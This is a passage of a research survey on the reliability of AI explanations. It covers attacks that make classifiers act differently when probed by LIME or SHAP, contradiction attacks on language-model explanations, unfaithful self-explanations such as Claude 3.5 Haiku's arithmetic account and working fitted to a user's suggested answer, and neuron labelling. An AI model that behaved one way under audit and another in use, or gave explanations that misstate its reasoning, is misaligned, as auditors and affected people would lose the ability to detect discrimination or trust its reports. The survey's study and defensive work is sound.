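Slack and colleagues used three public datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their risk of reoffending, with race as the sensitive feature. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, with the percentage of residents who are white as the sensitive feature. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature. The discriminatory classifier used only the sensitive feature, so on COMPAS it labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone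 else low risk. The harmless classifier used one or two made-up features unrelated to race on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and the size of loan payments relative to income on German Credit.

On the plain discriminatory classifier, both methods ranked the sensitive feature first. The table gives the share of test cases in which it lost first place after the attack:

| Data and harmless features | LIME | SHAP |
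|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one feature | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS, two features | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime, one feature | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, two features | nearly all | 71% |
| German Credit, one feature | 91% | 85% |

In LIME's explanations, the sensitive feature still ranked second or third about as often as any other irrelevant feature. COMPAS has only seven features by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's count, so race must have reached the top three fairly often by chance, but a reader would have had no reason to single it out. In one example, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and that of the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42.

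SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Slack and colleagues attribute the lower figures for two made-up features to local accuracy, which gives SHAP a fixed total to distribute that it tends to spread over several features when no single one accounts for it. Race still ranked first in a third of SHAP's explanations for COMPAS with two made-up features, so they overstate the result when they write in their introduction that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

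The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original discriminatory classifier on every test case, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with it on only 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. The disagreements occur when the detector misclassifies a real record as a probe and the classifier applies the harmless rule. If that rule amounts to a coin flip, it matches the discriminatory rule half the time, so 25% disagreement would mean that the classifier applied the harmless rule to about half of the real communities. The classifier that fooled SHAP most thoroughly may therefore have been much less discriminatory than the original.

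The attack's success depends on how accurate its detector is. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed probes and false alarms against the detector. The attack did not fool LIME until the score reached about 0.8, but then it worked almost completely. It began to fool SHAP at about 0.45, but it hid the classifier's use of race entirely only when the detector was very accurate. Changing LIME's kernel width or distance measure made no difference, nor did giving SHAP a background of 5 or 15 typical cases instead of 10. Switching explanation methods did help, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP only sometimes fooled LIME.

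### Why the answers to probes were not enough

If $e$ and $\psi$ give the same answer on every altered copy, then for every simple model $g$

$$\sum_{x'} \bigl[e(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2 \pi_x(x') = \sum_{x'} \bigl[\psi(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2 \pi_x(x').$$

The same $g$ minimises both sides, so LIME must return the same explanation for the discriminatory classifier as for the harmless one. The warehouse argument applies here too, except that the owner has deliberately made two different models agree on the probe set. The explanation may well describe $\psi$ accurately, but $\psi$ is used for hardly any decisions about real people.

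An inspector with access to the code would quickly find the trick, because these classifiers consist of two rules and a switch between them. A more careful owner could train a single network to imitate the whole classifier, which would leave no switch to find. The inspector could still run real records through the network and trace how race affects its hidden units and, through them, its decision.

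An auditor could have caught this classifier without examining its internals. Comparing its decisions on real COMPAS records by race would have shown that every African-American defendant got one decision and everyone else got the other. An auditor who runs LIME on real cases already has those records and can get those decisions. LIME makes little use of them because it explains one case at a time, almost entirely from altered copies. The auditor could also change only the race in a real record. The result would usually still look like a real defendant, so the detector would probably treat it as real and the decision would flip.

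### The bouncer problem

In Slack and colleagues' attack, the auditor runs the explanation method herself. A company that supplies the explanation along with the decision doesn't need to fool a method, because it can make the explanation up. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a company to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

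A person's features are either legitimate, $x_l$, or ones the company wants to hide, $x_d$. The company first makes its discriminatory decision, $y$. It then finds another classifier that uses only $x_l$ and also gives $y$ for this person, and explains that one instead. Such a classifier always exists. If the person was refused, for example, the rule could be "refuse anyone with exactly these legitimate features and admit everyone else", though that would sound suspicious. In fact, half of all yes-or-no rules that use only $x_l$ fit, because every rule has an opposite and exactly one of the two gives $y$ for this person. A single explanation can therefore never reveal that the company used $x_d$.

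Two decisions can. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but get different decisions:

$$x_l^1 = x_l^2 \quad \text{and} \quad C(x^1) \neq C(x^2).$$

A classifier $C$ produces at least one such pair if it uses the hidden features, and none if it ignores them. Similarly, if the bouncer says he turned a guest away for wearing white shoes but admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes weren't the reason.

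To see how hard these pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and swapped four features between real profiles: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the applicant was a foreigner. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Getting that below 1% takes about 106 pairs at the first rate and 1,700 at the second. (Le Merrer and Trédan report higher figures, 160 and 2,555.)

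They take this as evidence that checking is hard in practice. It is hard for a single customer, particularly if the company limits the number of queries, but a regulator could run a few thousand. The networks were also ordinary ones, and the four features had little influence on their outputs. Changing the race in a single input would expose a classifier that decides by race alone.

### When the explainer is an opponent

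*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a company hardly needs to cheat. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank gains nothing from an explanation that helps the customer, and it can usually find a technically defensible one that suits its own interests.

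Their experiments suggest that whoever provides an explanation can choose from many. On a diabetes dataset, two standard models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. For a typical applicant in German Credit, more than 100 different changes would each have reversed the decision, and the bank could present any of them as what the applicant should have done. Changing the probe set can also change the explanation. In a made-up dataset with two groups of people, SHAP attributed a decision to one feature when its background data came from one group, and almost entirely to another feature when the data came from both.

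A customer who demanded the right to check the explanation would need to submit further cases to the classifier, and Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who can do that should test for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation. Sorting the COMPAS decisions by race is one such test. They concede that such a test may resemble an explanation method, but say the important difference is that the examiner designs it, not the company. Slack and colleagues' result shows that this isn't quite enough, because their auditor chose her own method and still got the wrong answer. Her test inputs must also resemble the cases the classifier receives in use.

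Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless to anyone who can query the model. An examiner faced with a hundred features has to decide which to test first, and an explanation she produced herself is a reasonable guide.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite the attack as one reason auditors need more than a model's answers. They propose also giving auditors "white-box" access to the model's weights, gradients and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to its code, documentation and training data. They argue mainly that a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that it doesn't.

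In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. If no program can work out a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity, politics is unlikely to influence the answers, even in conversations the auditor never tried. The same test could help clear a lender of using race. It is less useful for proving that a lender does use race, because a network may contain information it never uses. Methods that read internal activity can also be attacked, though by other means.

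To address companies' worries about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the company's offices or run their procedures on its servers without copying the weights. They cite nuclear inspectors, who work on site, as a precedent.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries, treating them as the minimum an audit requires. It claims that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true for the exact inputs submitted, provided the company deploys the same system that was inspected. The guarantee does not hold when an auditor generalises from LIME's altered copies to real defendants.

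### Probes that look real

The attack depends on telling probes from real cases, so an obvious defence is to make better probes. Suppose that the detector sees real and altered records equally often. Its accuracy can be at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With perfectly realistic probes the detector can only guess.

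*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) tests a version of LIME that draws its probes from a neural network trained to imitate the real data. This version detected biased behaviour more accurately than ordinary LIME on every dataset, but its accuracy ranged from about 2% to nearly 100% across the nine settings reported. Its accuracy fell in all nine when the attacker had a copy of the network, though it was still higher than ordinary LIME's.

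Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators with both LIME and SHAP, and gave the attacker the same generators. They report that realistic probes made both methods more robust, and that an older method called IME was already the most robust. They also claim that better sampling prevents the manipulation. This would follow only if the generator were so good that no detector could tell its probes from real data, and a company will often have more real data to train its detector than an auditor has to train a generator.

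Realistic probes also make it harder to separate the effects of different features. If nearly everyone in one neighbourhood belongs to the same ethnic group, a good generator will rarely change a person's race without also changing their address, so the probes contain little evidence about which one the classifier uses. The grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans3 caused the same difficulty.

### Looking for inconsistent answers

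In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) try to detect the switch between the two rules. Their auditor collects real records and the classifier's decisions on them, then compares each probe with its nearest neighbours among those records. If the classifier treats the probe differently from its neighbours, its answer on that probe is suspicious. CAD-Detect compares the answers on real records with those on probes to judge whether the classifier as a whole is switching rules, while CAD-Defend judges individual probes in order to repair the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this approach detected the deception and exposed the hidden features for both LIME and SHAP.

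The approach requires no access to the classifier beyond its final decisions, but it does need enough real records to establish normal behaviour. A classifier not built to deceive may also give unusual outputs for a large house at a very low price, because its training data contained nothing similar. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold for suspicion carefully.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then combined the two explanation methods by multiplying LIME's value for each feature by SHAP's. They hoped to keep LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's more gradual decline against strong ones, and the combined method appeared to do both. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell more slowly than LIME's.

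This is weak evidence of a defence, because the detectors in the test targeted LIME or SHAP separately. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one against the combination. An attacker might also exploit the multiplication. In Slack and colleagues' example, LIME gave race a weight of exactly 0 after the attack, and multiplying that by any SHAP value still gives 0. Chauhan and colleagues also did not test whether the combined method explains honest classifiers as well as LIME or SHAP does.

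### Explanations drawn from an ontology

Dalal and colleagues, in their 2024 work on labelling hidden units, list susceptibility to biased classifiers among the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP, and use concept induction instead. Slack and colleagues attacked only LIME and SHAP, so their results don't show whether ontology-based explanations are immune. Any conclusion about concept induction has to come from how it works.

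One advantage of concept induction is that its probe set normally consists of real photographs with real annotations, such as those in ADE20K. These photographs lack the noise and strange combinations of features that the detector relies on, so the classifier would treat them as real cases and apply its discriminatory rule. The positive and negative examples would then reflect that rule, so the attack should fail in its original form.

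But the attack doesn't strictly need fake inputs, only inputs that differ recognisably from those the classifier meets in use. ADE20K is a public collection, and anyone can download it. If $S$ is the set of photographs in it, an owner could in principle submit

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} \psi(x) & \text{if } x \in S,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Recognising a known photograph is easier than recognising one of LIME's altered records. If a classifier used $\psi$ whenever it recognised an ADE20K photograph, concept induction on ADE20K would describe $\psi$, in sensible words and with perfect coverage. This prediction would be easy to test by training such a classifier, running concept induction on ADE20K and on new photographs, and comparing the descriptions.

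Even if the classifier behaves the same everywhere, concept induction can miss discrimination based on a trait that the annotations don't record. If a classifier responded to the skin colour of people in ADE20K's pictures, concept induction would explain its behaviour in terms of whatever objects happened to appear with those people.

However, the ontology-based method Trepan Reloaded has the network label artificial examples. If those examples look different from real loan applicants, the original attack could work on it with little change, and preferring general concepts in the tree would not prevent it. KGRAG-Ex and XGRAG remove facts from a graph, and a model might learn to recognise graphs with missing facts.

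For concept induction, the best protection is to use photographs that the owner has never seen and that resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. This takes more work than making new probes for LIME, because someone has to take and annotate each photograph, while a program can generate LIME's probes by the thousand.

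## Language models whose explanations contradict each other or their own computation

LIME and SHAP use a separate program to query a classifier and summarise its outputs. Users can ask a language model directly why it gave an answer, and it will reply in fluent sentences. But this explanation is another output of the same network, produced without anyone inspecting the network's internal activity. It may draw on the activity that led to the answer, but nothing guarantees this. Researchers can compare the explanation with the model's other explanations, its answers to related questions, or measurements of its internal activity.

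### Two explanations that cannot both be true

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions. Their target was a model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It also writes a one-sentence explanation. Given a premise about a man in a red jacket who is snowboarding in midair, it produced these:

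| Hypothesis | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A guy is outside in the snow. | entailment | Snowboarding is done outside. |
| The guy is outside. | contradiction | Snowboarding is not done outside. |

The attack finds such pairs as follows:

1. It trains a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that might have produced that explanation.
2. It takes one of the model's explanations and writes sentences that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into a template typical of another label.
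3. It gives each of these sentences to the second network, which proposes a new hypothesis.
4. It gives the new hypothesis to the original model and checks whether the explanation matches one of the contradictory sentences word for word.

The attack found 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test cases. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, so they estimate about 443 valid pairs and a success rate of 4.51%. The true rate for this model is probably higher, because the attack misses contradictions worded differently from those it searches for. Camburu and colleagues also searched for contradictions by hand and found none.

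A contradiction between a model's explanations shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same photograph. It answers that there is an animal "because there is a dog", then that there is no husky "because there is no dog". The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question but not while processing the second. In that case both explanations are faithful, and the fault is in how the model reached its second answer.

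Something similar may have happened in the snowboarder example. In that model, a separate network chooses the label from the explanation rather than the original sentences, so the label "contradiction" did depend on the absurd claim about snowboarding. But that claim may not describe how the model came to write it.

### Using a knowledge graph to find contradictions and reduce them

Writing templates by hand is slow, and each new task needs new ones. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) instead used ConceptNet, the graph of everyday facts that Raman and colleagues scrambled. Their attack adds or removes "not", replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite in ConceptNet, or replaces the last noun with one that ConceptNet lists as different. On WT5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, the attack found contradictions for 12.88% of the sentence-pair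 test cases in 40 minutes. The older attack found them for 2.19% in ten days.

One premise described a man riding a dirt bike through the air in a desert. For "A man is on a motorbike", the model answered "entailment" and explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For "The man is riding a motorbike", it answered "contradiction" and explained that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

Jang and colleagues also used ConceptNet as a defence. They looked up triples about the things mentioned in the input, chose the highest-scoring triple for each, and added it to the input as text, much as KGRAG-Ex adds graph facts to a prompt. With (dirt bike, is a, motorcycle) in its input, the model answered "entailment" both times. The table shows the attack's success rate on the three models they tested:

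| Model and task | Without added facts | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| NILE, sentence pairs | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base, sentence pairs | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE, common-sense questions | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base, common-sense questions | 0.95% | 0.84% |

The improvement is modest except for CAGE, and for WT5-base on sentence pairs it is not statistically significant. Jang and colleagues also report that the added facts stopped the attack on 58% of the examples where it had succeeded, and that about 20% of the remaining inconsistent examples were new. Those figures would suggest that the attack's success rates fell by about half, but only the rate for CAGE fell that far.

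It is also unclear how the added facts help. In one case, a triple stating that dogs differ from cats removed a contradiction about a dog and a bird. Jang and colleagues think the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals. Given Raman and colleagues' results, though, a false or scrambled triple might have worked as well.

Even if the facts help, they make explanations more consistent, not necessarily more faithful. A model could consistently generate the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike even if that fact plays no part in its answers. Plausible explanations can also be inconsistent. On the common-sense questions, human raters scored WT5-base's explanations higher than CAGE's (0.55 against 0.43), but the attack succeeded more than twice as often on WT5-base.

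### What researchers have tested on newer models

These success rates are historical results from models that were tiny by current standards. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of either attack on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from different tests. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models still contradict themselves on simple matters, such as the date of an event, but it examined answers, not explanations. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models' written reasoning was inconsistent across altered versions of a question.

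*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own prediction, then tested whether the edit worked. Larger models succeeded substantially more often. This suggests that the old attacks' success rates are a poor guide to today's models, although a model that can find such an edit may still contradict itself elsewhere.

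Developers can also train a model so that its descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model that describes how it handles requests involving discrimination should then handle them that way. Training could achieve this by changing either the description or the behaviour, and a user might be happy with either. But as *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out, a model can behave exactly as its explanation suggests and still have reached its answer in another way. Checking how it reached the answer requires examining the model's internals.

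### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

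The computation the researchers traced looked different. One path estimated the size of the result, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another path worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers traced the prompt that asked for an explanation, they found the same paths behind the answer.

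A companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method:

1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the network. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute had up to 30 million "features", few of them active at a time, and many of them corresponded to something people can name, such as "ends in 6".
2. For a particular prompt, add a correction for everything the features fail to reproduce. Copy the network's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on, without trying to explain them.
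3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, and keep only the strongest links.
4. Go back to the original network, suppress some of the features and check whether the results match the links.

The last step is essential because the substitute could produce the right output in the wrong way. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, while the path for the rough size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Still, the experiments are good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the rough size separately, and that both affect its answer.

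The evidence that the model never carries a 1 is weaker. The corrections in step 2 have no readable meaning, so part of the calculation could be hidden in them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for another example, where they found no sign of a calculation the model claimed to have done. The model's account of its addition was also partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9. But nothing in the traced computation corresponds to the carrying or the separate sum of the tens that the model described.

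Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic in whatever way produced correct answers. That would account for the mismatch between its explanation and its computation, and the same could be true of many other skills. One sum is not enough to show how often such mismatches occur. The researchers got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

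Freezing the attention patterns also leaves gaps in the explanation. When the model picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph indicated that it chose B because B was the correct option, but not how it identified B as correct. Understanding a graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

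Some false explanations are easier to catch. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included a user's suggested answer of 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but tracing showed that it had obtained this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match, and anyone could run this check without examining the model's internals.

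### Whether explanations help people predict answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend models' explanations of their own answers. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age.

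They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven public datasets about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Each test worked like this:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about one case and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees that question and answer, along with a related case. It predicts what the first model will say about the related case.
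3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Earlier studies often inserted random words or had a language model invent the related cases, which could produce medically impossible patients. Mayne and colleagues mostly took real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and five predictors. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

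$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, NSG is one third.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on one diabetes dataset. These are averages, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse.

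Explanations misled all five predictors at once in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

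A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is good. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

An explanation might also help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families. The gap was largest for GPT-5 models, with an NSG of 35.9% for their own explanations and 31.7% for the replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3, with 35.0% and 33.2%.

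Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real, but the replacements delivered roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit required no self-knowledge. The rest could arise without the model observing a particular computation. For example, a model that strongly associates cholesterol with heart disease will tend to mention cholesterol in its explanations and rely on it in its answers.

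They also claim that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the replacement explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers. A fairer comparison would use an explainer that had studied hundreds of the first model's answers before trying to explain one.

### Testing the measures by editing a model

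NSG is one of many ways to score an explanation's faithfulness, but the right score is usually unknown. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases where it is known. They edited one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" should therefore be a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

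A good measure $\mathcal{F}$ should give the faithful explanation $u_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v_i$. Diagnosticity is the share of test pairs $Z$ for which it does:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u_i,v_i)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\mathcal{F}(u_i) > \mathcal{F}(v_i)\bigr].$$

Random scores would give 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven measures on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. One measure, CC-SHAP, appears twice because it works on explanations written before or after the answer:

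| Measure | What it tests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Does the answer survive a rewording of the reasoning? | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Adding mistakes | Does an error in the reasoning affect the answer? | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Early answering | Does cutting the reasoning short affect the answer? | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Does replacing the reasoning with dots affect the answer? | 0.266 | 0.824 |
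| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Do the same input words matter for the reasoning and the answer? | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Do the same input words matter for the explanation and the answer? | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | Does the explanation help a program predict the answer? | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | If an inserted word changes the answer, does the explanation mention it? | 0.000 | 0.000 |

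Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.50. None of the measures did significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning.

The bottom two rows understate how well those measures perform. Both give coarse scores, so the two explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. In one comparison, changing early answering from a yes-or-no score to a graded one raised its result from 0.030 to 0.752. CC-SHAP's extreme results are also doubtful because they come from the analogy task, where the edits seem not to have worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. For analogies, it did so less than half the time.

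Most of the edits also consisted of stating the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A method that changes the weights gave lower average scores for Qwen. Despite these problems, the study gives good reason to distrust a faithfulness score until someone has tested the measure on a case with a known answer.

### Predicting behaviour and describing computation

Mayne and colleagues' results show that a model's explanations help predict how it will treat similar cases, which may be all that a patient or a loan applicant needs. They don't show that the model went through the steps it describes. NSG could not have detected the mismatch between explanation and computation in the addition example. An observer who can add would predict the model's correct answers without any explanation, leaving no room for improvement, and the formula would divide by zero.

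Contradiction attacks alone cannot establish unfaithfulness in either sense, because the fault may lie in the explanation or the decision. Zaman and Srivastava's edits concern which fact an answer depends on. Although this is a claim about the answer's cause, behaviour can sometimes test it. In their study, simulatability is measured by having a program predict the answer to the original question, which both copies answer with "no". Asking whether Rihanna is a lawyer would separate them, so a measure that uses related questions, as NSG does, might pass where this one failed. By contrast, giving a model more sums would not reveal whether it carries the 1, unless it gets one wrong.

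## Labelling hidden neurons with an ontology

Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers takes a lot of human effort for a single prompt. A group at Kansas State University has developed a fully automated way to describe what happens inside a network. They adapted the logical search that Sarker and colleagues had tried on warehouse photographs in 2017. They sort photographs by how strongly each one activates a single hidden unit, or neuron, instead of by the label the network gave it. The search then returns a label for that neuron, such as "crosswalk".

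Dalal and colleagues described the method in 2023 and in 2024 added comparisons with two other ways of labelling neurons. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) combines these results and adds error margins and a study with human readers.

### How a neuron gets its label

The network is a ResNet50V2, a standard design for recognising images. The researchers trained it on 6,187 photographs of ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets, and it labels about 86% of validation pictures correctly. They study its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, because neurons near the output tend to respond to whole objects and not just to lines or colours. The procedure for each neuron is:

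1. Run 1,370 photographs from ADE20K through the network and record the neuron's activation for each one.
2. Find the highest activation. Photographs that reach at least 80% of it become the positive examples, and those that reach at most 20% become the negative examples. The rest play no part.
3. Match the objects in each photograph's annotations to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
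4. Run the search with a fast, approximate program called ECII. Keep the description with the highest coverage (the share of examples that it sorts correctly).

At this stage the label is only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers search Google Images for the label and run 80% of the pictures through the network. If the neuron activates for at least 80% of those pictures, they call the label confirmed. They use the remaining pictures to test statistically whether the neuron responds more strongly to them than to pictures found with other neurons' labels.

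### A crosswalk and a casserole

Neuron 1 had a highest activation of 10.90, so its positive examples were the photographs that reached 8.72 and its negative examples were those that stayed at or below 2.18. The search returned "cross_walk". For neuron 58 it returned "plank, casserole", meaning that a picture contains both. In the 2023 paper, the two labels did as follows:

| | Neuron 1, "cross_walk" | Neuron 58, "plank, casserole" |
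|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| New pictures of the label that activated the neuron | 88.7% (165 of 186) | 3.75% (3 of 80) |
| Pictures of other things that activated it | 28.9% | 3.9% |

Few of the new pictures activated neuron 58, even among those showing planks and casseroles. Its label does not describe the neuron, yet it has higher coverage than "cross_walk".

A high coverage score is easy to get if few photographs come close to a neuron's highest activation. Suppose a neuron has 3 positive and 1,300 negative examples. A description that fits no photograph is correct for every negative example, so its coverage is 1,300/1,303, or 0.998. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and the lowest coverage among the other 50 was 0.961. The average was 0.993 for the labels that passed the confirmation test and 0.992 for those that failed. Dalal and colleagues say they would have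 rejected labels with low coverage, but no label had low coverage.

Even when examples are chosen by internal activity, the search can produce a label like "plank, casserole", because it has no access to anything inside the network. It uses only two sets of annotated photographs, as it did with the warehouses, so any two neurons that produce the same sets get the same label. Each label is therefore a sort of input-output explanation of a single neuron. A correct label reveals something that the network's final answers could not, such as the presence of a crosswalk detector, but only the new pictures can show whether a label is correct. They immediately showed that "plank, casserole" was wrong. Nobody could check the ten warehouse descriptions this way without a network to test.

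The activation a neuron needs to pass is less clear. According to the 2023 paper, a picture counts only if it brings the neuron to 80% of its highest activation, which is 8.72 for neuron 1. The paper also reports that 43 of the 47 reserved crosswalk pictures reached that level and that the median activation was 4.13, which can't both be true. The 2026 article lists matching percentages for several neurons, such as 89.0% for "building", as the share of pictures with any activation above zero. So most crosswalk pictures do activate neuron 1, but much more weakly than the photographs used to label it.

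### How much a confirmed label proves

Twenty of the 50 active neurons had a confirmed label. On the reserved pictures, 19 of these 20 responded significantly more strongly to pictures matching their label than to other pictures. The exception was neuron 0, labelled "building", which activated for 81% of pictures of buildings and 73% of other pictures. The 2026 article reports 19 distinct confirmed labels in one place and 18 in another. There are 19 if "skyscraper", which two neurons share, is counted once, and 18 if "building" is also excluded for failing the test on the reserved pictures.

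The confirmation rule doesn't take pictures of other things into account, so a neuron that was always on would meet it for any label. Neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a highway), comes close to this, since it activated for 95.5% of pictures of central reservations and 85.0% of all the others. The statistical test is stricter, but it checks only whether the neuron tends to respond more strongly to pictures that match its label than to other pictures.

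A neuron can also respond to several things. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues repeated the test with the descriptions that ECII had ranked second and third. For neuron 43, the third description, "mountain", did better than the first, with 99.4% of mountain pictures activating the neuron. Neuron 29 had three confirmed labels, "lid, soap_dispenser", "faucet, flusher" and "potty, flusher", so it may respond to bathrooms in general. For neuron 50, "night_table" failed the test and "pillow" passed. The researchers acknowledge that the top label describes a neuron only partly and suggest combining several labels, though they leave open how.

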